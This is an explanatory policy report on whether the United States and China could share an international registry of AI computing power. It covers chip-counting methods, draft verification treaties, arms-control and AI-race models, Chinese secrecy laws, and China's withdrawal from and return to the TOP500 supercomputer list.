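# US–China Rivalry and a Shared Global Registry of AI Computing Power

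## What a compute registry is and who has proposed one

A compute registry is a maintained record of AI chips, their owners and their locations. Some versions would also record what the chips are used for. Since 2023, researchers have proposed international registries as a factual basis for agreements to limit the most dangerous AI development. Such a registry would be of little use without the United States and China, which together hold most of the world's AI chips. The two countries have no shared registry, meaning one that both contribute to and can rely on. Neither government declares its stock of chips to the other or to an international body, and the fullest public counts come from outside researchers using company accounts, customs records and satellite images.

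"Compute" means processing power. Training an AI model takes a vast number of multiplications and additions, and using the finished model to answer questions takes further arithmetic. AI chips do these calculations in parallel. One H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022 at about $34,000, performs roughly 10^15 (a thousand trillion) operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. A frontier AI project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips. Companies house them in data centres, warehouse-like buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling equipment.

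Chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them is misleading. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, therefore uses a common unit, the H100-equivalent, in *AI Chip Owners*, one of its open databases. The number of chips is multiplied by each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, divided by the H100's. For Google's TPUv7 the ratio is about 2.3, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on theoretical peak performance, and real performance can differ.

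### Why chips can be counted

A registry can track chips because each chip is in one place at a time and came from one of very few factories. Nobody could keep a similar registry of algorithms, because a thief can copy an algorithm without removing the original, and an engineer can remember the idea and take it to a new employer.

According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines used to make the finest features. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of enforcement schemes from the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) add that TSMC also joins the processor and memory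 into one package, and they see no alternative of comparable scale or yield. Because so few companies are involved, an inspector could in principle record every new chip as it leaves the factory and track it from there.

This argument is weakest for China. Huawei's Ascend chips come from a separate manufacturing chain, built up after American export controls cut the company off from TSMC. They made up roughly 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025, but a large share of China's output. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China by early 2026, at least by rated speed. An inspector posted at TSMC would see nearly everything that American companies buy but miss the biggest single source of new compute in China. To count those chips, a shared registry would depend on Beijing's declarations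 or on access to Chinese factories.

### Four levels of entry

"Registry" can mean anything from one number per country to a log of every job that every chip runs. The table separates four levels of detail. Its national total uses Epoch AI's ownership estimates, and its site entry comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The other two entries are invented for illustration.

| Level | What an entry records | Sample entry |
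|---|---|---|
| National total | All the AI chips in a country, or all that its companies own, as one figure | China: companies based there own just over 5% of world AI compute, end of 2025 |
| Site | A data centre's place, operator, type of chip and capacity | Horinger, Inner Mongolia; Huawei; Ascend chips; about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee |
| Individual chip | Serial number, present owner and place, and every earlier transfer | H100 no. 0417; left the factory in Taiwan in March 2024; to a server maker in April; to a cloud company in June; now in a data centre in Ohio |
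| Use | Which chips ran what kind of work, when and for whom | 4,096 H100s in Ohio; 1–21 March; one training run for a named developer; about 3 × 10^24 operations |

A country's share of AI compute depends on whether one counts the chips its companies own, the chips located there or the chips its companies use. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute. Yet about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, according to the country estimates listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which draw on customs records and include Chinese-made chips. Neither figure includes the computing power that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Ownership and use also differ in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI used some 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Nearly all of them belonged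 to cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so a registry that recorded only owners would list very few under OpenAI.

Most proposals would register individual chips, not just the sites that house them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give several reasons for tracking chips rather than buildings. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many data centres, so that no single site looks large, and a secret data centre may be hard to find. Chips are also closer to the activity an agreement would regulate, and their supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

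A record of use serves a different purpose, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator logs what its chips did, a verifier checks the log, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. For example, a site with 10,000 H100s supplies 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can confirm 7 million of these, the remaining 200,000 could yield about 3 × 10^23 operations at a realistic 40% of peak speed. That is too few to break a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, though unexplained chip-hours from several months or sites could add up to a violation. The calculation also assumes that the site has only 10,000 chips, so a log of use depends on a reliable list of chips.

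### From a research idea to draft agreements

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* set out an early version of the scheme as a way to check compliance with rules on large training runs. Chips would store occasional snapshots of the model they were training, inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the authorities would monitor the supply chain so that nobody could amass a large untracked stock. This monitoring would need a registry, because inspecting the chips on a list proves little if other chips are missing from it. In 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and many co-authors, argued that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, anyone can measure it and few firms make it. The paper discussed an international registry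 of AI chips among other measures.

Scher and Thiergart, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the idea to the United States and China. They suggest that their report can be read as an answer to how the two governments would check each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement on AI. The parties would first establish where the chips are, through self-reports backed by physical inspections or factory monitoring. They would then use cameras in the data centres or mechanisms on the chips to confirm that the chips had not moved. Inspections could start at once if inspectors had access, but the on-chip mechanisms need better protection against tampering than chips had at the time of the report.

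By 2026 there were enough such schemes to compare. Koopmanschap and Barten listed the measures in eight that specify enforcement in detail. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and the only other measure as common is on-site inspectors. The eighth, a plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button", would track chip production and control exports without such a registry. Five of the eight also call for reports on how the compute is used.

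The proposals set different size thresholds. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would license facilities from 10^17 operations a second, or about 100 H100s. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets its threshold ten times higher. A draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues would monitor anything with 16 or more H100s. At these thresholds, a registry would have to include university clusters and small firms, so national totals or a list of well-known data centres would fall far short of what it required.

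Seven out of eight is a high proportion, but it is limited evidence about political prospects because the proposals come from researchers and advocacy groups, with some overlap among the authors, and none is an offer by a government. Koopmanschap and Barten examine only technical feasibility. They do not assess legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, which they concede "may bind earlier than technical limits", or cover how the United States and China would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Scher and Thiergart assume committed support from key decision-makers. The literature has largely established that two governments determined to limit AI would want a list of chips, but it mostly does not address whether the United States and China would hand one over.

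### What outsiders already know

Some of the information a registry would collect is already public. Using Epoch's data, Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Outsiders could trace 15.7 million of them to an owning company and another 1.12 million only to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million or so belonged to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch had identified the facilities that housed about 15% of the total.

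These "chips" are probably H100-equivalents. Epoch puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents and describes that as roughly a quarter of the world's total, which gives the same 20 million. (By late 2025 the five largest designers had also shipped about 20 million physical chips, so the two counts are easy to confuse.)

The figure for facilities is out of date. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that its database of data centres covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI compute. The figure of 20 million for the stock is also out of date, since it describes the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, a tenth of that stock.

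To research sites, Epoch AI's staff start with news reports and satellite images, then work through building permits and company disclosures. They have to infer much of the ownership data. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's capital spending. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error in its handling of Oracle's chips that had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as it then attributed to all Chinese buyers.

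The Chinese figures are the least certain. Epoch assigns all Ascend chips to Chinese customers as a group, without naming companies, and its ownership estimates at first left out smuggled chips. It has since estimated that China acquired between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through smuggling by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. At the top of that range, China would have more smuggled compute than the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch could count through ordinary sales. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch's data to chart AI clusters by country, treated the Chinese values as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the infrastructure is opaque. They left China out of their chart of planned expansion.

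Satellites can help find large data centres but are of very little use for small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit at around 10,000 H100-equivalents, because a facility of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In the one open test they rely on, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A hundred H100s fit inside a 12-metre container. They roughly estimate that about a million chips worldwide would remain unaccounted for even after further tracing, which is also an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. They do not rule out that facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could stay hidden if their owners tried to conceal them.

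### What governments collect at home

A government can require its own companies to report what outsiders can only guess, and the United States nearly did. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to require reports on large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reporting for clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The rule would have given the American government a list of sites for its own use. The list would have been short, because the threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, a thousand times the level at which *A Narrow Path* would begin licensing. Washington's separate efforts to track exported chips grew out of export controls and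 have a different purpose.

China publishes its computing capacity only as a national total. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reports it in exaflops, units of 10^18 operations a second. In October 2023 the ministry and five other agencies set a target of more than 300 exaflops by 2025, with 35% in "intelligent computing", the official term for capacity suited to AI. The total also includes ordinary servers and supercomputers. Outsiders cannot convert it into a number of AI chips without knowing the mix of hardware and the numerical precision behind the count. The total does not show who owns the machines or where they are.

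## What registry entries would tell a rival

An inspector checking an agreement would need to know who owns a country's AI chips and where they are, and a sanctions official or a military planner could use the same facts. Information that proves compliance can also help a rival harm the state that provides it, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off is the main obstacle to agreements that limit weapons.

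Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for the lack of such agreements, is incomplete because it doesn't explain why a state refuses to let in enough inspectors to remove that fear. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. In their account, it believed that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Because of this obstruction, the inspections never reassured Washington, and this contributed to the 2003 war.

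### Two conditions for an agreement

Coe and Vaynman's model has an arming state, which might build new weapons, and a monitoring state, which watches it. The arming state promises to hold back, and in return the monitoring state offers it a better settlement of their disputes. Let τ be the probability that the monitoring state notices an attempt to cheat in any one period. The transparency condition sets a minimum for τ. Without the discount on future gains, it reads:

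[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The right-hand side is the expected net gain from cheating. λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within the period, G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapons than after the deal's collapse, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left-hand side is the expected penalty. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward and later withdraw. The monitoring state withdraws the reward if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become visible, or if monitoring detects a failed attempt.

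With invented values of S = 2, λ = 0.1, k = 0.3 and G = 10, cheating has an expected profit of 0.7, and τ must be at least 0.28 to deter it. Raising G to 15 raises that minimum to 0.56. Monitoring doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to improve as the gain from cheating grows.

The security condition sets a maximum. In simplified form it is:

W(τ) + R ≤ T

W(τ) is the monitoring state's expected payoff from breaking the deal and either attacking or building up its own forces, using what it learned from monitoring. R is the arming state's expected payoff from shutting out the inspectors and arming openly. T is the total value of peace to both states. If W + R exceeds T, no division of the benefits will keep both states in the deal. W rises with τ whenever monitoring reveals militarily useful facts, so too much monitoring can push W + R above T.

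An agreement needs a τ between the minimum and the maximum, and such a τ may not exist. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results hold when both states can arm, as the United States and China can. They also consider monitoring that reveals only whether a state is complying. W would then stay flat, and a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. A registry's prospects therefore depend heavily on how much its entries reveal beyond compliance.

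According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worse for objects that are small, quick to deploy or hard to tell from civilian goods, because checking them requires more intrusive inspections. It's also worse where other secrets are "colocated" with the object. AI chips are small, and the same chip can serve a hospital or an army. Vaynman and Volpe add in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that states do not want to limit valuable civilian uses of such technology.

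On colocated secrets, Coe and Vaynman contrast a country that has a free press and civilian-owned sites with one that has a government-controlled press and military-owned sites. The United States is close to the first, but China is harder to place. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 opinion essay in the Cairo Review, argues that the companies developing China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no link to the military. American export controls are based partly on the opposite view.

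### What one line gives away

Suppose a registry entry gives a place, an operator and a stock of 100,000 H100-class chips. A rival can assume 40% of the peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and work out the largest run the site could complete in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

The rival can check this against the limits in the draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a level the site would pass in about seven hours. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10^25, which the site would reach in just under three days. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both set the limit at 10^27, which would take the site about 290 days.

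The result is the maximum number of operations one site could perform over one period. The developer may be using the chips to answer customers' questions instead of training a model, and it can link several sites for a larger training run. The entry also doesn't show how good the developer's algorithms are, and better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations.

How much the entry adds also depends on what the rival already knows. Satellites can reliably pick out sites with 10,000 H100s. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes other ways to find undeclared clusters, including infrared images, social media posts and the records of data-centre suppliers. A rival would therefore probably already know of a site with 100,000 H100s, and the entry would mainly give it more precise information. It would learn something from an entry for a cluster of 100 chips that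 it could not learn from satellites.

A truthful declaration of China's national total would also give a rival one number in place of a wide range. Epoch AI's figures for ordinary sales and smuggling add up to between 1.4 million and 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The same arithmetic gives a national ceiling of between 4 × 10^27 and 9 × 10^27 operations in 90 days.

### Four costs of disclosure

The US needs only an organisation's name and address to sanction it. Exporters need a licence to supply foreign organisations on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, and the department often refuses to grant one. The Cairo Review describes how the list grew to cover companies across China's semiconductor supply chain. The department also added Chinese supercomputing centres after they published details of their machines. A chip-level registry would add serial numbers and earlier transfers. If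 an H100 had entered China in breach of export controls, investigators could use a truthful entry to trace it back through each middleman to the original buyer. Beijing would be supplying evidence against its own firms and helping Washington to close the route.

American owners have less to fear, because they bought their chips lawfully and China makes few of the parts. But Beijing has some leverage. It answered the chip controls by restricting critical minerals and rare earths, and a list of the largest American sites might help it choose whom to pressure.

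Entries could also help an attacker. The Cairo Review essay warns that, as companies approach AI of human-level generality, uncertainty could lead either government to consider cyber or physical strikes on the data centres that train the most advanced models. A registry would show attackers which sites hold the most capacity, and show hackers which chips and operators to study for weaknesses. Since satellites already reveal the coordinates of large sites, the operators of small or hidden ones would lose the most protection. China would probably lose more than the United States, because outsiders know less about its sites.

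Monitoring can also expose whatever is near the chips. Scher and Thiergart advise countries to build AI data centres away from sensitive military installations and other data centres, so that close inspection reveals less. This may work for new sites, but it doesn't help with those already in use.

In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites this case and recommends limiting data-centre inspections to the largest clusters. In the United States, the objections to a registry would come from private cloud companies. Exact entries would replace outsiders' rough estimates, and each company would learn how much capacity its competitors had and when more was arriving. Microsoft might therefore worry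 as much about Google's access to the registry as about Beijing's.

China's most sensitive commercial figure is probably Huawei's output of Ascend chips, which also indicates how far the country can manage without American chips. A registry limited to large clusters might still reveal that figure. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks, and a rival could estimate Ascend production the same way from a partial list of consecutively numbered chips. Huawei could prevent this by numbering its chips at random.

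Finally, the totals would show which country was ahead. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company Anthropic, argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, and calls chips the most important ingredient in AI. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with Chinese developers, but many officials in Washington share its view. For them, accurate American entries would give Beijing a total to aim for and a way to measure its progress.

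Washington could treat either a high or a low Chinese total as a reason to tighten export controls, since a low one would suggest that the controls were working and a high one that they were leaking. Research on conventional arms races suggests another reason for Beijing to stay silent. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites the political scientist Andrew Kydd's finding that states with a reputation for weakness tend to arm in private because this gets them better terms in bargaining.

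Beijing's most important question is how the United States would use a decisive lead, and American entries would not settle that either. In the model of *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), the leading state knows whether it would use powerful AI to violate its rival's sovereignty, but the rival can only guess. The rival can learn what the leader could do from a count of its chips, but very little about what it intends.

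### Secrecy laws

Chinese law already restricts what companies could contribute. In China Daily's English text of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), Article 36 forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. This would cover a request from American export-enforcement officers, but it might not cover an international registry, which need not have a judicial or law enforcement role.

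The same law protects "core data", which includes data related to national security, the national economy, the people's welfare and major public interests. A national list of AI chips could easily qualify. Gibson Dunn (2021), an American law firm, reports that breaking the core-data rules can bring fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.56 million), loss of business licences and criminal liability. It adds that the law does not identify the authority whose approval Article 36 requires.

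China revised its State Secrets Law in February 2024, effective 1 May. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) explains that the revision kept the original definition of a state secret. That definition is broad, and Article 13 includes secret matters in economic development and in science and technology. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* singles out a new Article 64 among mostly minor changes. The article deals with "work secrets", which are unclassified information whose release would have an adverse effect.

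Lawyers disagree about how broadly Article 64 applies. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School told NBC Chicago that individual departments might apply the label "overzealously". Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* gives a calmer assessment because the rules apply mainly to government agencies and related bodies. Even on this narrower reading, the rules could cover some records a registry would need. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, approves AI data centres and tracks the country's computing capacity, so its files are an obvious source for a Chinese declaration.

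Individuals also face a risk under China's Counter-Espionage Law. As revised in 2023, Article 4 defines espionage to include illegally supplying documents and data that bear on national security and interests, even if they are not state secrets. A Chinese engineer who sent details of a data centre to a foreign-run registry without permission could be prosecuted.

The main restrictions in American law apply to officials. Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to withhold export-licence applications and related information from the public unless it finds that release is in the national interest. The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of title 18 of the US Code, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential business information without legal authority. Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies refuse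 public requests for such information. The department could therefore have a detailed list of American chips but need specific legal authority to show it to China.

These laws would not stop a registry that both governments wanted. Article 36 directs the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity, and American law allows authorised disclosure. The laws do make it hard for companies or research institutes to start a list informally for governments to adopt later, because Chinese participants would need official approval from the beginning.

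### Whether openness calms a race

The best-known formal model of an AI race gives reason to doubt that openness would offset some of these drawbacks by making the race less dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams that each have a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much each team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

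In the model, for two teams with an enmity of 1 and μ = 3, the risk of disaster is zero when neither team knows either team's capability. It is about 15% when each knows only its own and about 30% when both know both. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When both capabilities are known, any close race is dangerous, because even a strong team cuts corners if its rival is just behind.

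The ranking can reverse. With enmity and μ both at 0.5, the risk is about 67% under full knowledge and 78% under private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that openness can be safer when enmity is low and capability matters little, and that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach. Their warning about information has had more lasting influence than these qualifications, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) repeats it.

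Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. A state whose score is d above its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. When m is 0, each state has an even chance, and as m grows, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100%. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 about 95%. In their main example, with capabilities of up to 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous above it. When m is low, luck matters so much that cutting corners gains a state too little to be worth the risk, even when it knows its rival is close.

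They expect m to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when success depends on ideas nobody has had yet. Training larger versions of familiar AI models looks more like the first case, which would make openness riskier. If further progress needs a new method, the conclusion changes.

Historical examples suggest that disclosure can speed up a rival's programme, but so can secrecy. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried its own satellite programme and had one in orbit four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between the 1970s and 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. But Soviet secrecy led Washington to overestimate Soviet missile numbers in the late 1950s and speed up its own programme. These examples illustrate how the mechanisms might work, but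 are too few to test the model.

The missile case exposes a weakness in both models. They assume that a state knows the true odds of facing a strong rival, even if it doesn't know its rival's actual capability. Real governments often don't know those odds and may plan for the worst. The Cairo Review essay argues that closed development and lack of dialogue make worst-case planning more likely, and that a belief in Washington or Beijing that the other side is ahead could matter more than the real balance. If secrecy regularly leads governments to overestimate their rivals, it is more dangerous than either model implies.

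Both models also fix each side's capability at the start, so a state that discovers it is behind cannot buy more chips. In practice it could, and disclosure might prompt it to. This matters because in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, the state that is behind holds off from using a risky technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable.

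A registry would show a wide gap today because Chinese companies own so little of the world's AI compute. In both race models, a large and visible gap makes the leader more careful. But the relevant gap is in AI capability, which depends on more than chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released advanced models in late 2024 and early 2025 despite the export controls. A registry could show two countries far apart in chips while their best models were close enough to tempt each to cut corners.

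## The TOP500 supercomputer list and China's withdrawal

Chinese institutions have already had to decide, on a smaller scale, whether to report their computers, as they would under a registry. The TOP500 ranks the world's 500 fastest computers among those whose owners choose to report them, and it is the closest thing to a voluntary world register of large machines. It began in 1993 as an exercise for a small conference in Mannheim, Germany, and has been published every June and November since. China once had more entries than any other country, but its institutions then stopped reporting their fastest machines. In June 2026, one of them returned to the list with a computer that entered in first place.

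### What an entry contains

To join, an operator runs a test called Linpack and submits the result through the list's website. The computer scientist Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the TOP500, introduced the test. The machine has to solve n equations with n unknowns in 64-bit arithmetic, which is more exact than AI training needs. For large n this takes about (2/3)n³ operations, and dividing that number by the running time gives the score. The winner in June 2026 was LineShine, in Shenzhen. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, gives n for its run as 37,647,359, and Lockwood gives the time as 16,181 seconds, about four and a half hours:

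(2/3) × 37,647,359³ ÷ 16,181 ≈ 2.198 × 10^18 operations a second

This matches the 2.198 exaflops on the list, but operators run the test themselves, so the match shows only that the figures are consistent. Dongarra did go to Shenzhen to see the machine, according to *Siêu máy tính Trung Quốc LineShine vượt Mỹ giành ngôi nhanh nhất*, from the Vietnamese news site Soha.

Besides the score, the top-ten table in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists each machine's site, builder, processor, network, number of cores, theoretical peak speed and power draw. Operators can leave fields blank. For example, Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud system with H100s that ranked seventh in June 2026, has no power figure. An entry is roughly a site-level registry record with extra engineering detail, but it omits what the machine is used for.

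Even so, a rival can learn something about chip supply from it. LineShine has 13,789,440 cores, with 304 in each processor, so whoever makes the processors has produced at least 45,360 of them.

### From first place to silence

A Chinese machine first led the list in 2010. According to VOA's *Who is the strongest computer in the world?*, Chinese machines took first place on 11 of 20 lists over the following decade. Tianhe-2, which led from 2013 to 2015, ran on Intel processors. Its successor, Sunway TaihuLight, used Chinese-designed processors and held first place until an American machine overtook it in June 2018.

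By then Washington had begun adding the owners of these computers to the Entity List. In 2015 it added the National University of Defense Technology, which built the Tianhe machines, and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. In June 2019 it added the manufacturer Sugon, the chip designer Hygon and the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. In April 2021 it added the centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, along with chip designers including Phytium and Sunway Microelectronics. The Wuxi centre was listed even though its computer, TaihuLight, used Chinese processors and was openly entered in the rankings. The rankings probably did not contribute to any of these decisions, because American officials hardly needed them to find national centres that bought American parts.

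China's next generation of machines did not appear on the TOP500. Outsiders know of the Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3 through scientific papers, some of them entries for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for supercomputing research. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) reports that the new Sunway has 102,400 nodes, each with a peak of 13.824 trillion operations a second, for a total of 1.42 exaflops. The papers don't include a Linpack score. Dongarra said in 2022, in the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*, that without one the performance of OceanLight and Tianhe-3 "remains a mystery".

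The number of Chinese entries kept rising for a while and peaked at 227 in November 2019, compared with 118 American entries, according to the announcement that CDRInfo reproduced. It fell to 173 by mid-2022, 134 by June 2023, 104 by November 2023 and 80 by June 2024. It was 62 in November 2024, when Hsiao (2024) noted in *China's influence wanes in global supercomputing rankings amid US restrictions* that China had contributed no new machines.

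China's count can fall without any computers being switched off, because the speed needed for 500th place rises with every edition and a country that submits nothing new loses its older entries. Hsiao attributes part of the fall to the listing of Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, in March 2023. Inspur's entries dropped from 43 to 11 between June 2023 and November 2024, but they would also have dropped if Inspur's customers had stopped submitting for some other reason.

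### When and why submissions stopped

Published accounts give at least five different dates for China's withdrawal from the TOP500. Balci (2026), in *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*, writes that China had submitted no new supercomputer since 2016. insideHPC, a trade publication, says China stopped submitting in 2017, and Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500* (2026) dates its last Linpack result to 2019. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* puts the end of flagship submissions at around 2021, while Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) gives 2023.

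The two earliest dates fit only China's flagship machines. No new flagship entered the list between TaihuLight in 2016 and LineShine ten years later, but the total number of Chinese machines rose from 219 to 227 during 2019. Zhou Yu, a geographer at Vassar College, told the South China Morning Post in 2022 that some Chinese universities were still submitting results. Most likely, the national centres stopped submitting first and most other operators had followed by about 2023.

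The most direct testimony about why China stopped submitting comes from a Chinese supercomputing scientist quoted anonymously in 2022 in South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. He said that submissions had "halted indefinitely" and blamed trade frictions with the United States. He wasn't authorised to speak to the press, and one unnamed source is weak evidence. But according to Tom's Hardware, Dongarra has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit. Zhou doubted in 2022 that there was an order from the top, because the universities were still taking part. Both accounts could be true if the restriction covered only certain institutions.

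Dongarra told VOA in 2022 that he thought TSMC in Taiwan might have made the chips for OceanLight and Tianhe-3, and that publishing the machines' performance might lead Washington to stop TSMC from working for China. On this view, China withheld the results more to conceal its supplier than to conceal the machines' speed.

Dislike of a foreign-run ranking is a weaker explanation, because insideHPC found that China's own list of its top 100 supercomputers also leaves out the exascale machines (those capable of at least one exaflop). That list's leading entry is an unnamed "supercomputing center host system" with 160,000 processors. Loss of interest may account for some of the missing smaller clusters. ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) describes years of waning enthusiasm among submitters, and The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer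 Rankings This Time Around* (2025) reports that a centre at the University of Illinois also boycotts the TOP500.

### LineShine

LineShine beat El Capitan, which the US government uses to maintain its nuclear weapons, by more than 20%. Its processors, network and operating system are all Chinese. According to Dongarra's report, the manufacturer and fabrication process of the processor, the LX2, "are not stated". Jon Peddie Research has attributed the chip to Huawei, and Tom's Hardware suggests that the Chinese foundry SMIC is the obvious candidate to have made it, but nobody has confirmed either. An operator can therefore submit a system to the TOP500 without disclosing who made its processors.

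The machine was publicly known before June. In April 2026, *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) described it as having 20,480 nodes with two LX2 processors each, which implies a peak of 2.5 exaflops. The TOP500 entry added a tested score, the power draw and a somewhat higher processor count.

LineShine's builders have said much more about its design than about why they submitted it, and the Shenzhen centre did not immediately answer Reuters. The best account of their reasoning is second-hand, from Soha, which reports that Dongarra said the team had built LineShine without state money and so saw no restriction on entering it. This would fit a rule that binds state-funded projects. The funding claim needs some caution, because LineShine is housed in a national supercomputing centre and its chief designer, Lu Yutong, directs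 the national centres in both Shenzhen and Guangzhou, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026).

LineShine kept first place in November 2026, but China's total fell from 30 in June to 18. TOP500 (2026) wrote that "No other big system from China was reported". ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом*, a Russian report, describes a smaller new entry from China Telecom's cloud service, CTyun HPC, with processors from Hygon and accelerators from MetaX, both Chinese chip designers.

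### Was the supplier the reason?

Tom's Hardware argues that China could safely disclose LineShine because Washington had no Western parts left to cut off. If that holds generally, China should have kept machines with vulnerable foreign suppliers off the list after the sanctions began and listed the rest.

| Machine | Main processors | On the TOP500? |
|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2, 2013 | Intel | Yes, before the first Entity List additions |
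| TaihuLight, 2016 | Chinese design | Yes |
| Sugon prototype, 2019 | Hygon version of an AMD processor, with AMD accelerators | Held back |
| OceanLight, about 2021 | Chinese design, factory unknown | No |
| CNIS, 2026 | Server processors and accelerators of unnamed make | No |
| LineShine, 2026 | Chinese design, factory unknown | Yes |
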